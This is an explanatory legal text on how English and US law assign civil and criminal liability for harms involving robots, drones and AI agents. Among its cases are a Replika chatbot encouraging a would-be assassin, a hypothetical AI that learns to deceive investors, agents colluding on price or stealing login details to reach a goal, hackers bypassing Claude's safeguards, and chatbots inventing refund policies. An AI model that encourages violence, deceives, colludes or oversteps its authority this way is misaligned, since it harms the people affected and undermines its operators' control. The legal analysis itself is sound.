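# Civil and criminal liability for harms committed with robots, autonomous systems and AI-enabled devices

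## How the law assigns responsibility for harm done with a machine

Robots, autonomous vehicles, drones and AI programs ("devices") can injure people and take their money, either because someone intends it or because something goes wrong. Liability is legal responsibility for such harm, and it can mean punishment, paying compensation, or both. Neither England nor the United States has a separate code for devices. Their courts apply the law of assault, theft, fraud, carelessness and defective goods, most of which judges and legislatures made with people and ordinary tools in mind. In the US, much of that law is state law, so liability for the same harm can differ between states.

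### Criminal charges and civil claims

One event can lead to both a criminal and a civil case. CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, a US teaching text, gives the example of a driver who causes serious harm. The driver may be guilty of a crime and also liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Different parties bring the two cases, for different purposes and under different rules.

In a criminal case the state normally prosecutes, and if it wins, the court punishes the offender, for instance with a fine or prison. In a civil case the victim sues, usually for money to make up for the loss. The two overlap somewhat, because criminal courts can also order an offender to compensate the victim, and US juries can add punitive damages to a civil award when the conduct was bad enough.

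Criminal cases also have a higher standard of proof. Prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. A civil claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities and American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. An acquittal therefore does not rule out a successful civil claim over the same event.

This gap can matter a great deal with devices, because the dispute is often about what happened inside the machine. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, notes that if nobody knows why an AI system produced a certain output, it may be hard to prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Such doubt can defeat a prosecution even when a civil claim could still succeed.

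### What makes a crime

Most crimes have two parts, a wrongful act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that the guilty mind matters because criminal punishment can be severe, so societies mostly keep it for people who acted deliberately.

When a person has used a device on purpose, the criminal act is often easy to prove. The *Model Penal Code*, a 1962 template that many US states have copied in part, defines an act as a bodily movement, so typing a command or pressing a button counts. A failure to act counts only if the offence itself or some other legal duty requires action. A passer-by who sees a robot out of control and doesn't switch it off normally commits no crime, but a guard whose job is to stop it might.

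The guilty mind causes more trouble. The Code ranks four mental states, and a man with a drone can illustrate all of them:

- Purpose, or intention: he steers the drone into a neighbour's face because he wants to hurt her.
- Knowledge: he flies it through a packed doorway to reach the other side, with no wish to hit anybody but practically certain that he will.
- Recklessness: he films a crowd from just overhead although he has seen the battery warning and knows the drone may fall.
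- Criminal negligence: he makes the same flight and never thinks about the battery, though any reasonable pilot would have checked it.

Proof of a higher mental state also satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If the definition of an offence specifies no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. The Code's definitions also influence courts outside the states that adopted them. The American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021) reports that Justice Elena Kagan relied on them to separate purpose and knowledge from recklessness in a federal sentencing case. English law has a similar idea of recklessness, which the Law Commission describes as being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. Strict liability offences require no guilty mind for at least one of their elements. Flying an unregistered drone could be such an offence if the statute makes no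 allowance for honest mistakes.

Deliberately avoiding knowledge of a fact is a poor defence, because the Code treats a person who is aware of a high probability that the fact exists as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not. Criminal negligence under the Code requires a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take, while a civil claim can succeed on ordinary carelessness.

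These are all states of mind of a person, which makes them hard to apply when a device causes the harm. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write to investors without human review. The system learns to send false statements because they win more business. English law makes it an offence to make such statements knowingly or recklessly in order to induce an investment, but no employee knew of any particular falsehood. To prove recklessness, the prosecution would have to show that the company was aware the system might send false statements and unreasonably ran that risk. If it cannot, there is no crime, even though investors signed agreements because of the false statements.

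Criminal law also holds accomplices responsible, meaning people who intentionally assist or encourage another person's crime. Just Security stresses that knowing about the crime is generally not enough. The required intent is hard to prove against the seller of a general-purpose program with millions of lawful customers.

### Civil claims without a guilty mind

A claimant who sues in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it by failing to meet the required standard, and that the breach caused a loss for which the law gives compensation. The claimant does not have to prove that anyone meant harm. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* sets out these elements for English law, and CALI's *Negligence Elements and Defenses* divides US negligence in much the same way. To establish causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened but for the breach,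 and that it was close enough to the breach in law, which depends largely on whether a reasonable person could have foreseen it. A later event, such as a stranger's crime, may break the chain of causation.

The Law Commission applies these elements to the example of a household robot. Its makers have followed every applicable standard, and it has never hurt anyone in a huge number of tests. Then it injures an infant while cleaning a home, and nobody can find out why, though it may have misidentified the child as rubbish. Foreseeability is a smaller obstacle for the family than breach. A harm can be foreseeable even if it is very unlikely and nobody could have foreseen exactly how it would happen. But breach is hard to prove, because makers who took every reasonable precaution were not careless.

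Two other kinds of civil liability can help a claimant in that position, or one whose careless defendant has no money. Vicarious liability makes one person, typically an employer, liable for a wrong that another, typically an employee, commits in the course of the work. Product liability makes producers, and sometimes importers or sellers, liable for harm that a defective product causes, in many cases without proof of carelessness. According to the Law Commission, the European product rules of the 1980s were partly meant to place responsibility on those in the supply chain best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. The infant's family would still have to show that the robot was defective.

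### Why the device is never the defendant

Nobody can sue or prosecute the device itself in any of these cases, because a defendant must be a legal person and AI systems have no legal personality. A legal person is someone or something that can hold rights and owe duties in its own name, such as a human being or a company. The *Model Penal Code* defines a "person" to include any human being and, where relevant, a corporation or association. A judgment against a robot would also achieve little, since the robot owns nothing it could use to pay the victim and has no liberty that prison could take away.

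Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that wherever the law has ruled on the matter, it classes AI as an object. When an object does harm, either a person is responsible, as a dog's owner is for the dog, or the event counts as an act of God. Courts use lawsuits that name goods as the defendant, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), to decide who is entitled to the goods when the owner is absent or unknown. Alexander and colleagues point out that this form of action ascribes no responsibility to the casks. Medieval Europeans did sometimes treat a harmful object as a culprit, on the theory that it held an evil spirit, but modern law has dropped the idea.

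Several US states now deny AI legal personhood by statute. *Personhood Status* in the Idaho Code (2023), a provision from 2022, does so while expressly preserving the personhood of companies. *Legal personhood restricted* in the Utah Code (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for a list of things that includes AI, weather and astronomical objects. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with an act that, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such laws for permanently closing a scientific question, but also reports that the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI".

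California addressed that problem more directly with a 2025 statute. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The defendant can still contest causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault. The statute probably matters more in court than the bans on AI personhood, which mostly restate existing law. In England, a July 2026 legal statement on AI harms also starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality, Freshfields reports. Proposals to give AI some legal status of its own have not been adopted.

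### Who can be the defendant

A claimant or prosecutor therefore has to look for people and organisations around the device:

- The developer builds the system, for example by training an AI model or writing the software around it.
- The manufacturer makes the physical product, often with somebody else's software inside.
- The deployer puts the system into service, as a security firm does with a patrol robot.
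- The owner holds title to the device and may never touch it; a leasing company is a typical case.
- The user gives the device its task.
- The outside attacker has no right to use the device at all, and takes it over or tampers with it.

A company can fill several of these roles or share one with other companies. A single AI product may involve one firm that prepares the training data, another that trains the general model and a third that adapts it to a specific job, perhaps all in different countries. The Law Commission gives the example of a healthcare provider that uses an AI system for diagnosis. The provider can stop using the system at any moment but may have had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the data never meets a patient but may have affected the results considerably. The Commission considers it unclear at present what each of them owes the patient.

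Attackers are usually the most to blame, but they may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, so victims have a strong reason to seek compensation from a company with insurance.

### How much the human controls

Responsibility also depends on how much the human decided and how much the human left to the device. Under remote control, a person chooses each movement as it happens, as when a pilot flies a drone with a joystick. An instructed device receives a specific act, such as paying a named invoice, and works out the steps. A self-directed device receives only a goal or a general job, and chooses both the acts and the steps.

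AI agents, meaning software that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, can work in this last way. (The term can mislead lawyers, who use "agent" to mean a person with authority to act for someone else.) In one example from the Law Commission, a person asks an AI agent to plan and book a holiday, and the software picks the destination, searches for a hotel within the budget and makes the bookings. The Commission also describes the possibility that the AI agents of two competing businesses collude on price without either business knowing.

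The vaguer a person's instructions to a machine, the harder it is to prove that the person intended the harm. A pilot who steers a drone into somebody's face plainly meant to do so, but someone who asked software for a cheap holiday may not have meant for it to cheat a hotel. Carelessness does not become harder to prove in the same way, because it can be careless to give a powerful program a vague goal and no supervision. A device's autonomy can also change during use. A patrol robot may run by itself all night until a guard takes the controls, so a court would need to know who or what was directing it at the moment of the harm.

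### Three examples

In example A, a security robot patrols the lobby of an office building. One company manufactured it, another wrote its software, and a security firm operates it for the building's owner. One evening the robot grips a visitor's arm and breaks it. There are three versions of what happened:

- A guard at the control desk, who has quarrelled with the visitor, ordered the robot to do it.
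- An outsider hacked the robot, using a factory password that nobody had changed, and gave the order.
- Nobody gave any order. A faulty sensor misjudged the distance to the visitor, and the gripper closed.

Example B involves no physical injury. A user gives an AI agent access to the web and to the user's bank account, and the agent moves $50,000 into that account from a stranger's. The user may have told it to make exactly that transfer. Alternatively, the user may have told it only to raise the balance and gone to bed, and overnight the agent found the stranger's login details online and used them.

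In example C, a fraudster clones the voice of a small company's managing director from recorded speeches, using a program that anyone can buy. The fraudster then phones the company's bookkeeper in that voice and asks for an urgent payment to a new supplier. She believes the caller is the director and sends the money. By the time the real director hears about it, the receiving account is empty. The voice program worked as its seller advertised, and the bookkeeper made the payment herself, with the authority to do so.

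## People who deliberately use a machine to injure or steal

Liability is easiest to establish when a person deliberately uses a device to hurt people or take their property. That person commits the act by commanding the device, and does so with a guilty mind. Causation is rarely in dispute, because the defendant intended the harm. Just Security notes that criminal law has traditionally treated the operator of a technology as the responsible party. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) finds serious gaps in the law on AI agents, but calls the case of the "criminal user" straightforward.

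### Tools and innocent agents

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Secondary Liability*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, defines a principal (the main offender) as someone who performs or causes the criminal act with the required guilty mind. Someone who orders a robot to strike a person has caused the blow, and so can be a principal without touching the victim. The same reasoning applies to someone who throws a stone at a person, sets a dog on a neighbour or leaves a bomb under a car.

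Courts reach the same result when the go-between is a human who does not know what is going on, whom lawyers call an innocent agent. LawTeacher's *Parties to Crime Lecture* divides innocent agents into people who lack the guilty mind and people who have a defence, such as insanity. In the old English case of *Saunders and Archer*, which Krook retells, a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder and the wife was innocent. vLex's *Secondary Liability In The Criminal Law* explains that a person who uses an innocent agent commits the offence as a principal, not an accomplice.

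A device is normally a tool, not an innocent agent. The doctrine of innocent agency exists for cases where another person stands between the offender and the harm. A free, informed choice by another adult usually breaks the chain of causation, but someone who acts through ignorance or incapacity has not made such a choice. A robot is not a person and makes no choice that the law recognises, so the doctrine is not needed to connect the offender to the harm.

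The guilt of someone who orders a crime hardly depends on whether the AI agent that carries it out is called a "tool". Krook objects to the word because AI agents plan and make decisions, which is a fair description of the technology. But even if a court compared the software to a person without a guilty mind, the user would still be a principal, guilty of the same offence. Krook reports that in November 2025 the AI company Anthropic identified Chinese hackers who had bypassed the safeguards on its model Claude and used it against thirty targets, succeeding against a few. The software carried out most of the operation, but the hackers had started it for that purpose.

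The distinction between using a device and using an unwitting person could matter in unusual cases. A human courier who discovers the truth and carries on becomes guilty too, which a device cannot do. Some offences also require a personal act, such as driving. In *R v Millward* (1994), an English court upheld the conviction of an employer who had sent a worker out with a dangerously defective trailer, on the basis that he had procured the worker's bad driving. A self-driving vehicle may have no driver whose act anyone could procure. Prosecutors can avoid this problem by charging murder or assault, since the definitions of those crimes do not depend on how the harm is inflicted.

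Krook also suggests that a user who merely orders an AI to commit the final act would be liable as an accomplice or for conspiracy, but this seems doubtful. According to vLex, accomplice liability at common law requires proof that someone else committed the offence, and an AI system cannot commit one. Conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people. It is therefore safer to charge the user as the principal, though the analysis changes if the AI agent hires human workers, who may be innocent or guilty themselves.

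### Injuring somebody from a distance

English law distinguishes battery, the use of unlawful force on someone, from assault, making someone expect immediate unlawful force. Many American statutes use "assault" for both. A person can commit either offence from a distance. A pilot who hovers an armed drone in front of a woman's face to frighten her commits an assault if she expects it to strike at once, even if it never touches her.

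The closest English precedent is *Director of Public Prosecutions v K (a Minor)* (1990), in which a 15-year-old schoolboy took a test tube of acid out of a chemistry lesson. He panicked when he heard people coming, poured the acid into a hot-air hand dryer and went back to class, meaning to return. The dryer blew the acid into the next user's face. Lord Justice Parker held that someone who pours a dangerous substance into a machine "just as truly assaults the next user" as if he had switched the machine on himself. It did not matter that the boy was elsewhere at the time or that the victim set the machine off. The court also treated a defendant who gave no thought to the risk as reckless. The Court of Appeal soon rejected that part of the reasoning in *R v Spratt*, but the rejection does not affect the liability of someone who intends to hurt the victim.

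In the "ordered to" version of example A, therefore, the guard who told the robot to break the visitor's arm is as guilty as if he had broken it with his own hands. A broken arm can amount to grievous bodily harm, which means really serious injury. If the prosecution proves that he intended such an injury, he is guilty under section 18 of the Offences Against the Person Act 1861, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. If he foresaw only some lesser harm, section 20 applies, and the maximum is five years. Under the *Model Penal Code*, purposely causing serious bodily injury is aggravated assault. At trial, the parties would mostly dispute the evidence about who was at the control desk, what the command was, and what purpose can be inferred from the quarrel.

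### Taking property with a drone or a program

Under England's Theft Act 1968, a person commits theft by dishonestly appropriating property that belongs to another, intending to deprive the owner of it permanently. Appropriating property means assuming any of the owner's rights over it. A pilot whose drone hooks a parcel off a doorstep has appropriated the parcel by the time it leaves the ground, even if it never reaches him. Under the *Model Penal Code*, theft includes unlawfully taking or exercising control over another person's movable property with the purpose of depriving that person of it.

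In English law, emptying someone else's bank account can be theft even though nothing physical moves. The balance is a debt that the bank owes its customer, and the customer's right to that money is property that a thief can appropriate. In the 1990 *Osman* extradition case, the High Court held that sending a telex instructing a bank to debit someone else's account was itself an appropriation. The same seems to apply when a person has an AI agent send the instruction electronically.

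In the "told to" version of example B, the user has stolen the $50,000, because the user chose the account, knew it belonged to a stranger and ordered the transfer. An honest belief in a legal right to the money would be a defence in England, but the user has no such belief. American prosecutors could charge theft under state law and, depending on how the agent got in, federal computer or fraud offences. The mental element of the federal computer statute can be hard to prove when software acts without instructions, but it is fairly easy to prove when the user ordered the break-in. Prompts and chat logs may serve as evidence, as Krook points out, so an AI agent's user may leave a fuller record of intention than most thieves do.

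Information cannot be stolen under the Theft Act because it is not property. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student who got hold of an exam paper in advance, meaning to return it, had therefore not stolen the information in it. A person who sends an AI agent to copy a rival's files does not steal their contents, but may commit an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

### When sending in a machine counts as burglary

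Burglary generally requires an unlawful entry into a building together with another crime or the intention to commit one. English judges long ago held that pushing an instrument, such as a hook or pole, into a building was an entry if the thief meant to commit the further crime with it, but not if it only helped him to break in. In *R v Hughes* (1785), a drill bit that came through a door did not count as an entry because the men were using it only to make a hole.

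Under that rule, a pilot whose drone flies through an open window and takes a necklace has entered the house. If the drone goes in only to unbolt the door for him, he does not enter until he goes in himself. However, the Theft Act does not define entry, and it is uncertain whether the old rule survived the Act.

American states differ on what counts as entry for burglary. The Texas Penal Code defines it as the intrusion of any part of the body or of a physical object "connected with the body", which covers a pole much more clearly than a radio-controlled drone. In *People v. Davis* (1998), the California Supreme Court held that a man who passed a forged cheque through the chute of a walk-up window had not entered the building, because this did not violate the kind of interest in the building that burglary law protects. It also disapproved an earlier decision that had treated putting a stolen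 card into a cash machine as an entry. The case for treating a drone flown through somebody's bedroom as an entry is much stronger than it was for the cheque.

Some cases are not burglary on any of these views. If a thief hacks a cleaning robot that is already in the house, nothing enters from outside. An AI agent that gets into a bank's computer has not entered a building. The thief can still face other charges, but the offence affects the sentence. In England, the maximum is 14 years for burglary of a home and seven for theft.

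### When the device departs from the plan

A man who sends a drone with facial recognition to injure his former partner is still guilty of injuring a stranger if it strikes someone who looks like her. English lawyers call this rule transferred malice, and Americans call it transferred intent. The Crown Prosecution Service gives the example of a person who means to kill one victim, kills another by mistake and is guilty of murder. The rule also covers the poisoned apple case, in which the husband meant to kill his wife but killed his child.

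An intention to cause harm transfers only to harm of the same kind. In *R v Pembliton* (1874) a man threw a stone at people he had been fighting and broke a window. His intention to hit them did not make him guilty of maliciously damaging the window. If someone aims a drone at a person but it misses everyone and smashes a windscreen, the prosecution must prove that the attacker was reckless about damaging the windscreen, or charge an attempt to injure the person.

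A harder case arises when a user orders an AI agent to rob one company and it picks an easier target instead. The Crown Prosecution Service notes that transferred malice does not make an accomplice liable when the principal deliberately chooses a different victim. A defence lawyer might try to extend that rule to software, but software is not a principal, and a court could equally treat the switch as a malfunction of the user's tool. The *Model Penal Code* offers a more useful test. Where intention is an element of the offence, the actual harm must either differ from the intended harm only in who or what suffers it, or be of the same kind and not too remote or accidental to affect liability fairly. A predictable change of target would probably meet this test, but a bizarre one might not.

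The device may also do more than its user ordered. Krook argues that the user is liable for a more serious crime of the same kind if he foresaw that it might happen. That argument relies on a 1984 decision, *Chan Wing-siu*, which the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* (2016). Courts now treat foresight only as evidence of intention. *Jogee* concerned human accomplices, but it would be odd to apply a harsher rule to the user of a machine. Foresight can still be enough for offences that require only recklessness.

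If the guard in example A ordered the robot only to grip the visitor's arm, and it squeezed until the bone broke, the guard may escape the section 18 charge but not all criminal liability. The unwanted grip was already a battery, and the English offence of assault causing actual bodily harm does not require him to have foreseen any injury.

A user who gives a vague order may still be criminally liable for what follows. The Crown Prosecution Service cites a member of a terrorist organisation who guided a car full of attackers without knowing whether they planned a shooting or a bombing. He was guilty because the attack fell within the range of crimes he meant to assist. By the same reasoning, a user who orders an AI agent to rob a stranger by any method that works can be guilty without knowing which method it will use. Intention can also be conditional, as when a user orders a robot to take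 a bag and to hurt the owner if she resists.

### When the harm comes long after the order

A defendant must have a guilty mind at the time of the guilty act, a requirement known as coincidence, but need not still have it when the harm occurs. If a woman programs a drone in March to attack her neighbour in June, the relevant act is the programming, and she intended the attack then. Forgetting about it by June, or trying and failing to call the drone back, does not make her innocent, although remorse may shorten her sentence.

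Liability is harder to establish when a person forms the intent to harm only after innocently setting the device in motion. English courts have dealt with this difficulty in two ways. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a driver stopped his car on a police officer's foot, perhaps by accident, and then deliberately left it there. The court treated the whole episode as one continuing act, so it was enough that he formed the intent partway through. In *R v Miller* (1982), a squatter's cigarette set fire to his mattress while he slept. He was guilty of arson because he woke, did nothing to put the fire out and moved to another room. The court cited *Miller* in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Santa-Bermudez* (2003). The position is much the same for a user who accidentally sends a robot towards somebody, notices, and lets it continue because he wants that person to be hurt.

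### Attempts and recent prosecutions

A deliberate attack can be criminal even if the device fails. English law punishes an attempt once the defendant, intending the crime, has done something more than merely preparatory. The *Model Penal Code* requires a substantial step that strongly confirms the criminal purpose. Pressing the button to launch an attack is enough under either test, even if the device's battery is flat.

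Skyler Philippi, a Tennessee man, planned to destroy an electricity facility near Nashville with a drone carrying explosives. According to the US Department of Justice, agents arrested him at the back of a vehicle with the drone switched on and the armed explosive beside it, ready to attach. His lookouts were undercover investigators. He pleaded guilty to attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction and attempting to destroy an energy facility, and the maximum penalty was life in prison. ABC News' *Man pleads guilty to neo-Nazi-inspired plot to bomb Nashville energy facility* (2025) dates the arrest to November 2024 and the plea to September 2025.

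Other plots stop before the device is ready. In June 2026 federal prosecutors charged five men over an alleged drone plot against a UFC event at the White House. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reported that the men had guns, a target list and a marked-up map, but that the charging documents confirmed a gap between their chats and a flight-ready explosive payload. Such a gap weakens a charge of attempt, but not necessarily one of conspiracy, because the core of that crime is the agreement itself. An English drone-smuggling case shows how conspiracy charges work. The Attorney General's Office's *Sentence increase for man plotting to smuggle drugs into prison* reports that Dimitrije Dragovic pleaded guilty to conspiring to get prohibited items into a prison and was sentenced in February 2026 to two years and two months. The Court of Appeal later increased the sentence.

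In January 2025, Peter Akemann's drone hit a firefighting aircraft during the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles and put the aircraft out of service. Akemann did far more physical damage than Philippi, but he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft (DroneXL, 2025).

### When a chatbot encourages the offender

On Christmas Day 2021 a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. Three weeks earlier he had joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, and told his companion, "Sarai", that he was an assassin. Krook quotes the chatbot as calling his purpose "very wise". When he considered acting sooner than planned, it told him that would be all right.

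In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), the judge accepted that Chail was psychotic by the time he reached the castle. One psychiatrist considered him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. But Chail had thought of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, before the psychosis, and had bought the crossbow in November, before he joined Replika. The judge found his responsibility "still significant". The chatbot had told Chail that his purpose was to live, and the judge accepted that Chail remembered this at the castle and abandoned the plan.

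Chail pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. He received nine years' custody, beginning in a secure hospital, and a further five years on licence. On the first charge, the judge, Mr Justice Hilliard, reduced the sentence by fourteen months for mental disorder and then by a third for the guilty plea. He made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement.

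Because Chail pleaded guilty, no jury had to consider whether the chatbot affected his guilt. Such a defence would have had little chance. When a human friend encourages a crime, the friend becomes an accomplice and the offender is still guilty. Krook cites *R v Giannetto* (1997), where the court considered that saying "oh goody" to a man who announces that he will kill his wife could be enough to make the speaker an accomplice. A chatbot cannot be an accomplice, so of the two, only Chail could be guilty.

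### Executive Order 14409

American policy also relies on existing crimes. Section 4 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcement of three federal statutes, on identity fraud, computer misuse and wire fraud, and of all other applicable federal criminal laws. The order creates no new offence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the Attorney General's task as ongoing, with no stated due date.

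Section 4 covers only people who use AI to access or damage a computer illegally, or who use AI during such access to further another crime. It expressly includes sending AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for later criminal use. The user in example B, who orders an agent to break into a stranger's account, fits this description. The guard in example A does not, because he had permission to use the control desk. Nor does a fraudster who clones a voice and makes a phone call without breaking into any computer. Prosecutors can still charge them under whatever laws apply, but section 4 does not make their cases a priority.

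### What the victim can claim

Civil law is also fairly settled here. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the July 2026 legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only non-deliberate harm. Victims of deliberate harm can use some of the oldest civil claims.

Battery, which is intentional, unlawful physical contact, is also a tort. The victim does not have to prove injury, though injury increases the damages. English law traditionally requires the contact to be direct, but courts have interpreted "direct" broadly. In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773) a man threw a lighted firework into a market, two other men threw it on to protect themselves and the goods on sale, and the first thrower was liable to the person it finally hit. In the US the contact may be indirect, and the defendant need only have intended the contact. The guard in example A would therefore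 have to pay for the visitor's broken arm even if he had intended only a painful grip.

Trespass to goods covers direct interference with things in someone's possession, such as using a drone to knock over a parked motorcycle. Conversion covers more serious interference, where the defendant treats the goods as his own, and the usual award is their full value. If someone uses a drone to steal a parcel from a doorstep, the parcel's owner could sue the pilot for both.

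These claims are poorly suited to money in a bank account. In *OBG v Allan* (2007) the House of Lords refused to extend conversion to intangible rights, so in England the stranger in example B could not sue in conversion to recover the $50,000. Some American courts allow a conversion claim for a specific, identifiable sum. In England the stranger could instead claim in unjust enrichment, which requires the user to give back a gain made at the stranger's expense. The stranger would not have to prove that the user intended the transfer, so this claim could succeed even if the user blamed the AI agent.

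## Fraud committed by machines, and fraud committed on them

The crimes in the previous section mostly involve hurting someone or taking something, whereas fraud consists of lying for gain. A court must therefore ask who made a statement, whether it was false and what that person knew. Software can complicate these questions when it produces the lie, as the voice program does in example C, or when a fraudster lies to it.

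### The elements of fraud and deceit

The main English offence is fraud by false representation, under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006. The prosecution must prove that the defendant dishonestly made a false representation and intended by it to make a gain, cause a loss or expose someone to a risk of loss. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, or might be. The jury judges dishonesty by the standards of ordinary decent people, applied to the facts as the defendant believed them to be. The crime is complete once the defendant makes the representation, even if nobody believes it or loses any money. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

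American federal prosecutors usually charge wire fraud. They must prove a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, an intent to defraud, and an electronic communication that crossed a state or national border. The Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that the falsehood must also be material, meaning capable of influencing the recipient's decision. The English offence has no materiality requirement, a difference that matters when the recipient is a machine.

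The civil counterpart is the tort of deceit. The claimant must show that the defendant made a false statement, knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and intended the claimant to act on it. The claimant must also have acted on it and lost something as a result. Carelessness is not enough. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company were not liable for falsely telling investors that the company had the right to use steam power, because they honestly believed that it did. American law is similar, except that the claimant's reliance must also have been justifiable. Deceit covers purely financial loss, which the law of negligence often excludes.

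### Cloned voices and faces

On these definitions, the fraudster in example C is clearly guilty. A representation can be implied, so using the managing director's voice amounts to claiming to be the managing director, even if the caller never gives a name. The caller knew the claim was false and made it to get money. In England the crime was complete during the phone call, before the bookkeeper had paid anything. The caller's identity was the reason she paid, so in the US the crime is wire fraud if the call crossed a state or national border. US federal law also counts a voice print as a "means of identification", so a prosecutor might add a charge of aggravated identity theft, which carries two more years in prison.

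Theft would be a riskier charge in England. In *R v Briggs* (2003), the Court of Appeal held that someone who tricks a victim into making a bank transfer does not thereby appropriate the victim's property, because the victim makes the payment. If the company could find the fraudster, it could sue in deceit for everything it lost.

The bookkeeper has committed no crime, since she honestly believed the caller, but her employer might still try to recover the money from her. A Scottish publisher tried this against an employee who had paid about £193,000 to someone impersonating her boss by email. The Court of Session rejected the claim in *Peebles Media Group v Reilly* (2019).

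The best-known case of this kind involved faces as well as voices. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer. The employee was suspicious, but then joined a video call and saw what looked like the officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people), which the police believed the fraudsters had made from public footage. The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million, or about US$25 million. The police had announced no arrests when Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim, and Arup has not announced recovering any of the money.

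Acting quickly makes a large difference to whether stolen money is recovered. In March 2025 a finance director in Singapore sent about US$499,000 after a similar video call, but became suspicious when the callers asked for more, and went to the police. The police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the money within days.

### False statements that nobody asked a chatbot to make

In example C a person chose the lie and used software to deliver it, but chatbots also produce false statements that nobody chose. For example, a shop's chatbot might invent a generous refund policy, and a customer might buy something because of it. Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, points out that the traditional English rules on misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency, which are hard to find here.

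A court would first have to decide whose statement an AI's output was. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, no English authority settles whether an AI can make a statement on behalf of a legal person. The July 2026 legal statement on AI harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce coordinated, suggests that a business may be liable if it holds a chatbot out as communicating on its behalf or adopts what the chatbot produced. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that a court would probably attribute the output of a chatbot on a company's website to that company. A person who merely passes on text as AI-generated, without knowing or believing anything about its content, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

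American lawyers might reach a similar result through apparent authority, the rule that a business is bound when its own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone is authorized to act for it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects customers to make this argument about AI agents on company websites.

Even if the statement is the company's, deceit requires a guilty state of mind. According to the legal statement, quoted by Freshfields, deceit could arise only if the developer or user intended the AI to produce the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. A shop that discovers its chatbot is inventing discounts and leaves it running because sales have gone up could well be reckless, but one that tested the chatbot properly and didn't expect it to invent discounts is not.

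Many companies fall in between, knowing in a general way that chatbots make mistakes. If that knowledge alone were recklessness, nearly every business with a chatbot could be liable for fraud. *Derry v Peek* suggests that a court is more likely to ask whether the company was indifferent to the truth of what it told customers.

It is also unclear when the guilty state of mind must exist, because the people responsible may have finished their work long before the chatbot misleads anybody. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a comparable problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after B2C2's trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The buyer's side wanted to cancel the trades for mistake, which depended on what the seller knew, and the majority looked at what the programmer knew from the writing of the program until the trades took place. The same approach would fit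 deceit, although the programmer of a system that learns from data knows much less in advance about its output than B2C2's programmer did.

Customers can often avoid the problem by suing for carelessness instead. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

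The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected that argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt did not have to compare the chatbot's answer with the rest of the site. He received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal hears small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but it applied ordinary law, and an English judge would probably find its reasoning persuasive.

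In England, a customer in Moffatt's position could use the Misrepresentation Act 1967, which is even more favourable to the customer. If a false statement by one party led the other to make a contract, the first party must pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. The customer therefore does not have to find out how the chatbot works. These cases are usually not criminal fraud, which requires a dishonest person. Even the UK offence of failing to prevent fraud applies only if someone has committed fraud.

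### Whether a machine can be deceived

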